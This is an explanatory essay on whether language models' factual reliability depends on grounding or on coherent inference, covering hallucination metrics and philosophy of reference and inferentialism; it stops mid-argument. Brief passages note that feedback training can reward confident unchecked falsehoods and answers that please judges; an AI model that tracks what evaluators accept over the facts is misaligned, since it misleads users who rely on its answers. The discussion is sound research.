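# Does factual reliability in language models require grounding, or only coherent inference?

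## What factual reliability and grounding mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes write falsehoods that read just like their true statements. Researchers call a plausible falsehood presented as fact a hallucination. A model's factual reliability is how often its assertions about the world are true, considered together with how often it declines to answer. An assertion here is a claim put forward as true, rather than a stated guess, a quotation or a supposition.

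One common explanation for hallucination is that models lack grounding, a connection between their words and the things the words are about, because they learn from text. A rival view is that getting facts right depends more on inference, which means keeping track of what supports a claim, what follows from it and what it rules out. Both ideas come from philosophical theories of what gives words their meaning, which were not originally theories of mistakes. Whether either idea can explain how often a model is wrong depends a good deal on what "grounding" means and how one counts the mistakes.

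### How developers train a model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually comes next more probable in that context and the others less probable. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that the objective at this stage concerns only the distribution of tokens in the text.

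Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". At the last word, the model incurs a penalty of −log p(Canberra), where p is the probability it gave that word after the preceding ones. The penalty shrinks to zero as p approaches one. If a second document has "Sydney" in the same place, the same formula pushes the model towards Sydney. The formula treats both sentences alike because the training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. If the model ends up favouring Canberra, that is because more people wrote it. The model therefore learns a great many facts from what people wrote, but few on subjects they wrote little about. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors would arise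 even from a finite text with no falsehoods in it, for instance when a model has to complete a sentence about a birthday that the text never mentions.

The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor of text into something that answers questions. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then they usually have people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

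Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that training by human feedback does not check claims against the world. On their view, it gives a model no incentive to seek factual output and can favor answers that please. This is too strong as a general rule, since developers can tell the human judges to rank answers by truthfulness alone. But even then, the training relies on the judges' verdicts, so a confident falsehood that a judge did not look up is rewarded as much as a truth.

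Developers can also do without the judge. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rewarded a model for matching a stored list of accepted answers, and they point out that a correct answer missing from such a list counts as an error. Somebody consulted the world to compile that list, but only beforehand and only for the questions on it. When a user asks the finished model something new, neither stage of training provides another check against the world.

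### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

When a question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain by declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) poses 6,000 difficult factual questions and sorts replies into these three categories, plus a fourth, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

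The models work without search tools, under instructions to answer only if confident. A wrong answer is therefore close to a false assertion, whereas on a test that invited a best guess it would only be a wrong guess.

Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions. Then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

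The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. Of the rest, it gives the share that the model answered wrongly.

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions, and both learned the answers to the same 40 in training. On the other 60, a guess is right one time in ten. The cautious model guesses on 10 of the 60 and abstains on 50, while the bold model guesses on all 60.

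| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 + 1 = 41 | 40 + 6 = 46 |
| Wrong | 9 | 54 |
| Abstained | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 41% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 9/59 = 15% | 54/54 = 100% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 9/50 = 18% | 54/100 = 54% |

The bold model contains no information that the cautious one lacks, yet it scores five points higher on accuracy. Someone who believed every answer from the bold model would be misled more than half the time.

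Real models differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI compared two of its models from 2025. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. By the formula above, their hallucination rates are 99% and 33%. OpenAI defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, which gives 75% and 26%, so hallucination rates from different sources may not be comparable.

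The hallucination rate is also easy to misread on its own. A model that gets 95 questions right and the other five wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that refuses every question has a rate of zero. So a low rate, such as the 4% that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, should be read alongside an accuracy figure. Jackson and colleagues also combine the two kinds of result in an index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. The cautious model above scores 32 and the bold one −8. Oddly, a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero on this index and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

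### Errors about the world and errors about a document

A model can be wrong about the world, which is the sense of "wrong" used so far, or wrong about a text it is working from. Researchers call the first a factuality error and the second a faithfulness error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates factuality errors with a response that lists the important inventions of the twentieth century as the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device", which never existed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a faithfulness error, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the regulator rejected it.

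That summary is both unfaithful to the article and false, but a summary can be one without the other. If the article itself had the wrong year, a faithful summary would repeat the error, and a summary that gave the right year would be unfaithful. A test that compares answers with a supplied document therefore measures factual reliability only if the document is correct. AA-Omniscience supplies no document, so it tests answers against the world, or more exactly, against an answer key drawn from authoritative publications.

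Definitions of hallucination vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if they contradict the training data or reality. They also mention another common definition, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. Taken literally, that definition would include a lucky true guess but exclude a falsehood the model had copied from an inaccurate web page. It also uses "grounded" to mean roughly "supported by some text", which is very different from a connection between words and things.

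### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière found five different notions going under this one word.

Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and a map of Paris arguably does too. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and movement. Someone who has played football connects the word "football" to kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a boot on the ball.

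Relational grounding connects words to other words. Someone can learn part of what "bachelor" means by learning that bachelors are unmarried males, without ever meeting one. This sense of grounding is the closest to inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its role in reasoning. It is also the kind of grounding that training on text most obviously provides, because a model learns which words occur together.

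In communicative grounding, speakers work together to make sure they understand their words in the same way. For example, one person might ask another to repeat a garbled remark or to say which of two Johns they meant.

Finally, epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infectious blood diseases, took a patient's symptoms, searched its medical rules and facts, and suggested diagnoses and treatments.

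Two popular remedies for hallucination fit into this scheme fairly easily. Retrieval augmentation supplies epistemic grounding by giving a model documents found by a search when it answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model without search may already work somewhat like a knowledge base, given how many facts its parameters encode. Training on images supplies sensorimotor grounding, though only a thin kind. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, represents both as lists of numbers and learns to place the numbers for a caption near those for its picture. That links the word "football" to how a football looks, but not to how it feels to kick one.

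Neither remedy amounts to referential grounding on their account. A database entry about Paris is one more representation, and so is the list of numbers that encodes a photograph of it. Each must itself be connected to the city before it can connect a model's words to it. They therefore treat referential grounding as the basic sense, with an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may well consist entirely in the inferences they license. An inferentialist would extend that exception to many more words. The ranking concerns what a model's words are about. A document or a picture might make answers more accurate without helping the words refer to anything, and only experiments can show whether it improves accuracy.

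### Meaning, reference and truth

Discussions of grounding often conflate three questions: whether a model's words mean anything, whether they refer to anything, and whether what it says is true. The response describes the chromoflare device as enabling "seamless digital color transitions in electronic displays", which a reader can understand well enough to go looking for one. But the name refers to nothing, and the claim that the device was among the century's important inventions is not true.

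A missing referent accounts for some errors, but often the referent is there. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false, and it can be false only because "Paris" already refers to a city. "Paris is the capital of France" uses the same name for the same city, so the link between the name and the city cannot be what makes one sentence true and the other false.

The same holds for mistakes that models actually make. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. If the name in the question refers to Kalai at all, it refers to him in all three attempts, and it would also have referred to him if the model had given the right date.

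Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. They write that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have internal states that are about the world, and they take the possibility of error to be part of what representing is. They compare these states to neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. Certain optical illusions activate these neurons when there is no edge in front of the eye, and the neurons still represent an edge, but falsely.

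Researchers disagree about whether language models' words have meaning and reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that generated words can get their meaning from the human text they causally derive from, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, hold that the history of the words in the training text may be enough for reference, even if the model doesn't understand what they refer to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues the opposite, on the ground that anyone who borrows a name from other speakers must intend to use it as they did.

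If that last view is right, a model strictly speaking asserts nothing, and its wrong answers are strings of words that readers mistake for false statements. The number of errors counted would be the same, because "28.0" would still not match the answer key. An engineer who relied on that answer would still order the wrong amount of coke.

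## The referentialist case that words need a link to what they name

Referentialism is the view that meaning depends primarily on relations between expressions and things in the world. "Coconut" means what it does because the word is connected to coconuts, and a speaker's other associations with it are secondary. Referentialists disagree about what this connection requires. Strict referentialists require the speaker to have had some contact with the world, by seeing or handling things. Externalists hold that a word's history and the community that uses it partly determine what it refers to, so a speaker can rely on other people's connection to the thing. A model that has learned only from text fails the strict requirement, and philosophers dispute whether it meets the externalist one.

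### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words name, such as horses. Harnad had in mind the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He asked how symbols that a program handles only by their shape can mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them, and he called this the symbol grounding problem.

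His own answer was to tie the symbols to the senses. A system would store the shapes that objects project onto its sensors and extract the features that distinguish horses from other things. This is sensorimotor grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière do not count as a link to the horse itself. They find the same problem in language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) where older programs used symbols. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together, which makes a word's vector less arbitrary than a symbol's shape but does not yet link it to a horse.

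The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known modern version of the problem in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both speakers. The octopus has access to what Bender and Koller call form, the observable side of language, such as marks and bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Because the octopus has never encountered a coconut, they conclude that it cannot learn what "coconut" means.

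They also made a testable prediction, that the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, and a superintelligent octopus should do better still. The comparison is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, because a model has read a great deal about coconuts and catapults, while the octopus has only overheard two people. But the model has never perceived a coconut either, and enough text seems to make up for that.

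The remaining argument is about meaning rather than performance. A text-trained model receives only strings of words. The same strings fit many different pairings of words with things, so nothing the model receives determines what its words refer to.

### Swapping Gödel and Peano

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that the same sentences fit many pairings of words with things. For example, Kurt Gödel, not the older mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that any consistent set of axioms for it leaves some truths unproved). If we make "Gödel" refer to Peano and "Peano" refer to Gödel, and adjust the predicates to match, the same sentences stay true.

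| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Gödel" refers to | Gödel | Peano |
| "Peano" refers to | Peano | Gödel |
| "proved incompleteness" applies to | Gödel | Peano |
| "was older than" applies to | Peano, compared with Gödel | Gödel, compared with Peano |

On the swapped reading, "Gödel proved incompleteness" is about Peano, but it is still true because "proved incompleteness" now applies to Peano. "Peano proved incompleteness" is now about Gödel, and it is still false because the predicate no longer applies to him. "Peano was older than Gödel" also stays true.

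The same method works on any scale. Let π be a one-to-one rearrangement of everything there is. If a name used to refer to x, let it now refer to π(x), and if a predicate used to apply to x, let it now apply to π(x). Then "a is F" is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one, because π changes what the name refers to and what the predicate applies to in the same way. Sentences built with "and" and "not" keep their truth values because these words depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join or negate. Sentences with "some" and "every" also keep theirs, because the rearrangement neither adds nor removes anything.

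The swap also preserves which arguments are valid. An argument is valid if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. If the swap is carried out in every possible situation, no sentence changes its truth value in any of them, so the same arguments remain valid. A complete record of what follows from what, and what rules out what, would therefore leave open whether "Gödel" refers to Gödel or to Peano. This shows that inferential structure alone does not fix reference. It does not show that inferential structure cannot give words meaning, since an inferentialist such as Robert Brandom denies that meaning starts from reference.

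One can object that the swapped predicate is contrived, since it applies to Peano only because of something Gödel did. David Lewis argued along these lines that words refer to natural groupings of things where they can, which excludes most swaps. Others answered that "Gödel" refers to Gödel because of a causal connection with him. Putnam replied that a theory of causal connection is just more sentences, which a swap can reinterpret like any others. The usual response, which seems right, is that the causal connection itself determines what the name refers to, whatever anyone's sentences about it mean.

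Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye apply the point to language models in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and that produces text with the same statistical properties as English text. A model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same parameters as one trained on English and give the same answers.

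The swap in the permutation argument, though, doesn't change the truth value of any sentence, so a model whose words had the swapped referents would score exactly as well on a factual test as one whose words had the ordinary referents. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a system with only inferential structure to make more mistakes.

### Borrowing a name

If causal connections fix reference, a model may have them indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Referring this way would be difficult under an older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, which says that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On that theory, a speaker has to know something that picks out the right person.

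Saul Kripke argued that speakers can use a name to refer to someone even when they are almost wholly ignorant or mistaken about that person. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a logic student whose only information about Peano comes from a short text that wrongly credits him with the incompleteness proof. Luke repeats the claim in a message. If the name referred to whoever fit that description, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is plainly false, so it must be about Peano.

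On Kripke's alternative, someone first names a person or thing, and speakers then pass the name along. A person at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with "elm", and says something false if they point at a beech and call it an elm.

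Mandelkern and Linzen use this to attack the argument from form, because the strings a model receives have a history. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the pattern has no connection with Peano. A model trained on Luke's text does have one, through the people who wrote about Peano. They do not say that this connection is enough, and they leave open whether a model must also belong to the community that uses the name.

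Kripke also required that someone who borrows a name intend to use it with the same reference as the previous speaker. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the emperor's name in this sense. This requirement seems to be a problem for language models if they have no intentions.

Koch replies in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the intention serves a purpose, but that something else can serve it too. When a speaker first picks up a name, something must ensure that later uses continue the earlier ones. After that, it is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. An intention ensures the initial continuity in people, while training ensures it in a model by building the model to use words as its training texts do. Koch accepts that developers could build a system that deviated from human usage, but they have not built language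 models that way.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A person may have written "red" while looking at a beach ball, which a model without perception cannot do. The text may also record an apology or a warning, and Koch does not assume that models can apologise or warn. But these differences probably don't defeat Koch's argument, which depends on the name keeping its referent. People can use "Peano" for very different purposes and still be talking about the same man.

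Green would prefer a simpler argument, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, and the speaker may have said something true without knowing what. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that the words they produce have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one covers words such as "if" and "most" as well as names.

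But English and English* have the same grammar, so sensitivity to grammar cannot be what makes a sentence English. The Swahili sentence presumably counts as Swahili because of where the speaker got it, and if so, Green's route also relies on history.

### What a model's internal states are for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make one of a language model's internal states represent something, and set two conditions.

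One kind of link is causal and informational. A state of the system must carry information about a thing because of a causal connection to it, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. In a language model, the connection runs through the people who wrote the training text. This indirectness is not a serious problem, since most people also learned what they know about enriched uranium through other people.

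The other condition is a selection history that gives the state the function of carrying the information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by doing so. A state can be mistaken only if it has a function, because a function sets a standard that the state can fail to meet. A heart can fail to pump, but smoke without fire hasn't failed at anything, because smoke has no function.

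Training could provide such functions in two ways. If judges reward answers for being true, training strengthens the states that help produce true answers. Training on prediction alone may sometimes provide them too. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves from records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It developed internal states that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that games have fixed rules, and they expect ordinary text to produce the same result only in limited domains.

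The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that feedback, a fairly marginal part of training, should determine whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a model is and whether its states mean anything are separate matters. That seems fair, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that models trained without any human feedback also produce text that appears meaningful. An explanation of this has to rely on the argument from prediction instead, which is more limited than the argument from feedback.

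Training on feedback may also sometimes favour states that track what judges will accept over states that track the facts, because judges can reward a false claim they did not check.

### Names that a model invents

The discussion so far concerns words that appear in a model's training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had called him that.

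In a harder case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe the picture. The things named did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. It challenges the view that models, like libraries, only pass on meaning that people have already put into words.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways human intentions might give a model's words meaning. One is feedback, but they conjecture that models without it could do the task about as well. Another is the developers' intentions, but it would be odd if the same model's words had meaning when one team built it as a chatbot and none when another team built it to measure sentence probabilities. The person who wrote the prompt may have meant the new name to refer, but a machine might have generated the same prompt at random.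 Readers are the most promising candidate, but listeners could also learn from a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, without the croak being a word.

Their own suggestion is that, if interpretationism is true, models may have intentions and can name things much as people do. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Kripke's theory allows for such names, since a speaker can introduce one by stipulating that it refers to whatever fits a certain description. But somebody has to make the stipulation, which again raises the question of whether models have intentions.

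A coined name can also fail to refer to anything. "Chromoflare device", the name of a fictitious twentieth-century invention, comes with a description, as "Marion Starlight" does, but nothing fits that description.

### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Kripke that borrowing a name requires an intention. They go further, arguing that words have meaning on a given occasion only if somebody produces them with the right intentions, and that models have none.

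Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with a story about Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they will naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her statement true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, so her own intention seems to have settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. In their view, the intentions need not be conscious, and children have them.

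Their second premise looks weaker. They argue that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. That is true of the model's initial vector, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in which the vectors for different senses of an ambiguous word form separate clusters.

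Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. A vector that is specific to the animal sense of "bat" and influences the next word looks like a candidate for such an intention, although having different vectors for the two senses is not obviously the same as intending one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the vector represents bats at all, which leads back to the two conditions of Coelho Mollo and Millière.

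Referentialists accept that people learn from chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the reply, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and false. In this way, a string with no meaning of its own can still give the reader a true belief.

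### From reference to error

We can learn little about how a model uses a name from the name's history. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that philosophers too often picture reference as a line from one word to one thing. People judge whether others are referring to Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, tell it from other places, accept corrections and come back to it later. Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and social uses.

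Language models lack the memories and perceptions that people have of the things they name. But the ways people use names leave traces in text, and training turns these traces into numerical relations that help a model distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls any reference that a model gains this way derivative.

Luke's beliefs about Peano fit Gödel, so a profile alone would pick out the wrong man and cannot replace the causal chain. Rhee keeps the chain and uses the profile to explain how a model selects and combines what it has learned. On this view, a model can refer to the right city while drawing on the wrong information about it.

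Neither branch of referentialism explains when a system will make factual errors. The strict branch yields a prediction only with the added assumption that a system without contact with things will tend to say false things about them. A text-trained model has no contact with anything outside language, so this assumption, taken at face value, implies that the model should be as unreliable about the capital of Australia as about the feel of a football.

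A more sensible version adds that text should be a good substitute for contact when the subject is theorems or dates, but a poor one when it is how things look, sound or fit together in space. Models should then make more errors about appearance, sound and space, and training on images should reduce those errors.

The externalist branch explains less about error. Luke's false message and a logician's true one both refer to the people they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a case without reference, in which an untrained model happens to start out with exactly the parameters of a trained one. On their account, its states represent nothing because no training selected them. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model and get the same score on a test.

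An externalist who wants to predict errors therefore needs another premise, which could be that mistakes arise when several people share a name. Green cites Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. If training text conflated the two, a model might attribute facts about one to the other. But this would account for only a narrow class of errors. It would not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, unless each was the birthday of another person with that name.

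## The inferentialist case that meaning lies in inference

Inferentialists start with whole claims and how people reason with them, and only later explain what a single word such as "apple" refers to, whereas referentialists build up from words and the things they name to sentences and arguments. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wanted a theory that would explain concepts mainly by their role in reasoning rather than by how they arise from experience. Robert Brandom developed this idea into a full theory of language in the 1990s.

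Brandom (1999), in *Articulating Reasons*, imagines teaching a parrot to make a certain noise whenever it sees something red. The parrot might sort red things from others as reliably as a person does. But it isn't calling them red, because it draws no conclusions from the noise and can't give a reason for making it. A text-trained language model is nearly the reverse, since it has never seen anything red but can produce pages about what follows from something's being red.

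### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Suppose Ana looks at an apple and says, "This apple is red." In Brandom's terms, she undertakes a commitment. She offers the claim for others to use as a premise and becomes responsible for justifying it if challenged. She has an entitlement to the claim if she has the right to make it. Brandom (2018) holds that to understand her, a listener must know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

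Ana may be entitled to her claim because she saw the apple in good light, because someone trustworthy told her about it, or because she knows it is a ripe apple of a red variety. The claim commits her to others she hasn't stated, for example that the apple has a colour and takes up space. It also rules out the claim that the apple is green. She could say both, but Brandom calls the two claims incompatible because commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other.

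These connections depend on what "red", "green" and "apple" mean, not just on the logical form of the sentences. Sellars called such inferences material inferences. Another example is "This is an apple, so it is a fruit". In a logic textbook, this would count as incomplete without the premise that all apples are fruits, but Sellars thought it was good as it stood. Many everyday inferences would be much harder to complete. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) gives the example of someone who has twenty dollars and concludes that they can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. Strictly speaking, this also requires a bookshop that sells it and a way to get there, but people accept the inference unless they have reason to doubt one of these things.

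Brandom holds that inference comes before logic. When speakers say "if it is an apple, then it is a fruit", they put into words an inference they were already making. He also explains truth through inference. He starts with the difference between good and bad inferences that people recognise in practice, and explains truth as what the good ones preserve. Philosophers usually work in the other direction, defining a good inference as one that never leads from a true claim to an untrue one, which presupposes that we understand truth.

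A good inference can still have a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. If Ana believes the apple is red when it is green, she can reason flawlessly to the conclusion that it is the colour of a ripe tomato, and be wrong.

### Keeping score

People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. If Ana's friend Ben hears her remark about the apple, how he scores it depends on what he knows about the apple and the light.

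| What Ben knows | Is Ana committed? | Is she entitled? | Does Ben accept the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple is in daylight, and he can see that it is red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The only light is a red bulb, and Ana knows this | Yes | No | No |
| The only light is a red bulb, Ana had no way of knowing this, and he saw earlier that the apple is green | Yes | Yes | No |

When the apple is red and Ana sees it in daylight, Ben treats her as knowing its colour. When the light comes from the hidden red bulb, he treats her as having made a reasonable mistake. Once he tells her about the bulb, she has to withdraw the claim or find other support for it.

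### Weak, strong and hyperinferentialism

Brandom distinguishes three grades of inferentialism. Weak inferentialists hold that a claim must have a role in reasoning to have conceptual content, but they allow other requirements. Strong inferentialists hold that an inferential role is enough, provided that it includes perception and action as well as relations among claims. Hyperinferentialists hold that relations among claims alone are enough.

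Brandom holds the strong version, and the word "red" shows why. Part of its content lies in the circumstances in which people can properly call something red without inferring it from anything. Ana, for example, sees the apple and responds by claiming that it is red, which Brandom calls a language entry move. There are also exits from language into action. Someone who concludes "I ought to leave" has a reason to get up and go, and this connection to action is part of what "ought" means.

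Not every speaker needs to be able to make such reports. A blind person can use "red" competently among people who can see. Responding reliably isn't enough either, since a pressure plate that opens a supermarket door does that. The response must also have consequences in reasoning. For instance, if Ben thinks Ana reliably recognises red things in daylight, and she says this apple is red, he can infer that it probably is. Brandom calls this a reliability inference, and Ben can make it even if Ana can't explain how she recognises colours.

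Brandom calls it a platitude that without perceptual experience we could have no knowledge of contingent facts. Discussing Sellars in the workshop proceedings *Towards an Analytic Pragmatism* (2009), he treats observation reports as the final authority on empirical claims. His theory concerns what gives claims their content, and it includes observation, so the thesis that factual reliability requires only coherent inference is much stronger than his. Someone who wanted to drop observation would have to defend hyperinferentialism and also show that a speaker who reasons well will mostly say true things. Ana can work out by reasoning that her apple isn't both red and green, but she has to look at it to find out which color it is.

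### Inference learned from text

Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models fit inferentialism better than they fit theories based on reference. A language model learns material inferences, such as "it is an apple, so it is a fruit", from text in which people reason that way, without anyone giving it formal ones.

Arai and Tsugawa also look at how models handle words such as "it", which Brandom explains by their links to earlier expressions, before any link to things. They gave the language model BERT the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy" and examined its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the processing of another. They found strong links from "it" to "that" and "pig". This is one sentence in one small part of one model, so it illustrates their idea but doesn't really test it.

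The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that inferentialism puts too much into meaning. They argued that someone who infers that a cow is dangerous because it is brown has learned something about brown cows, but nothing about the words. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model encounters "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, as sentences in its training text, with no label to separate definitions from facts. They side with W. V. Quine, who doubted that anyone could sharply separate the two. If they are right, a model learns a language and many supposed facts in a single process, and can learn a falsehood about cows as easily as a definition.

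They acknowledge that Brandom's theory fits language models imperfectly. The theory describes separate propositions, while a model computes with continuous vectors. A text-only model also has no perception, so they classify it as hyperinferentialist and suggest that a model that also processes images could fit strong inferentialism.

To show how loosely a text-only model is connected to the world, they imagine replacing every instance of "Apples are red" in its training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably then output that apples are rainbow-colored. How an inferentialist should describe this depends on how far the change goes. If nothing else changes, the corpus still contains recipes and stories with red apples, and the new sentence conflicts with them. If a whole community said "rainbow-colored" wherever we say "red", including when they looked at apples, then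 "rainbow-colored" would mean red and the sentence would be true.

In the troublesome intermediate case, an editor carefully changes every passage about the colour of apples but leaves alone everything about rainbows and tomatoes. The text is then consistent and its words keep their ordinary meanings, but its claim about the colour of apples is false, and only someone who looked at an apple would find the mistake.

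Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that models understand language rather than merely simulate understanding. He is answering John Searle, who imagined someone who knows no Chinese in a room, following a rule book to produce convincing Chinese replies. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their form does not amount to understanding them. Havlík argues that even following the rules requires identifying a symbol and its position among other symbols, which he counts as a minimal kind of semantic content.

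That seems too little for an inferentialist, since a spellchecker does the same without registering what any word supports or rules out. Havlík himself denies that a program has understanding if it draws "red circle on the sea" by picking from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. His better argument is that neural networks learn patterns that nobody specified and apply them to new cases. Researchers can test whether those patterns include inferential relations.

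### Recovering entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, gave a mathematical answer to Bender and Koller's claim that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They proved that, if writers behave in certain ways, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is.

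In the simplest version, each writer picks sentences at random from those they believe. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then:

x entails y if and only if p(x, y) = p(x, x)

A writer who believes x but not y might write x twice, but would never write x and then y. So x followed by x is more probable than x followed by y if such a writer is possible, and equally probable if not.

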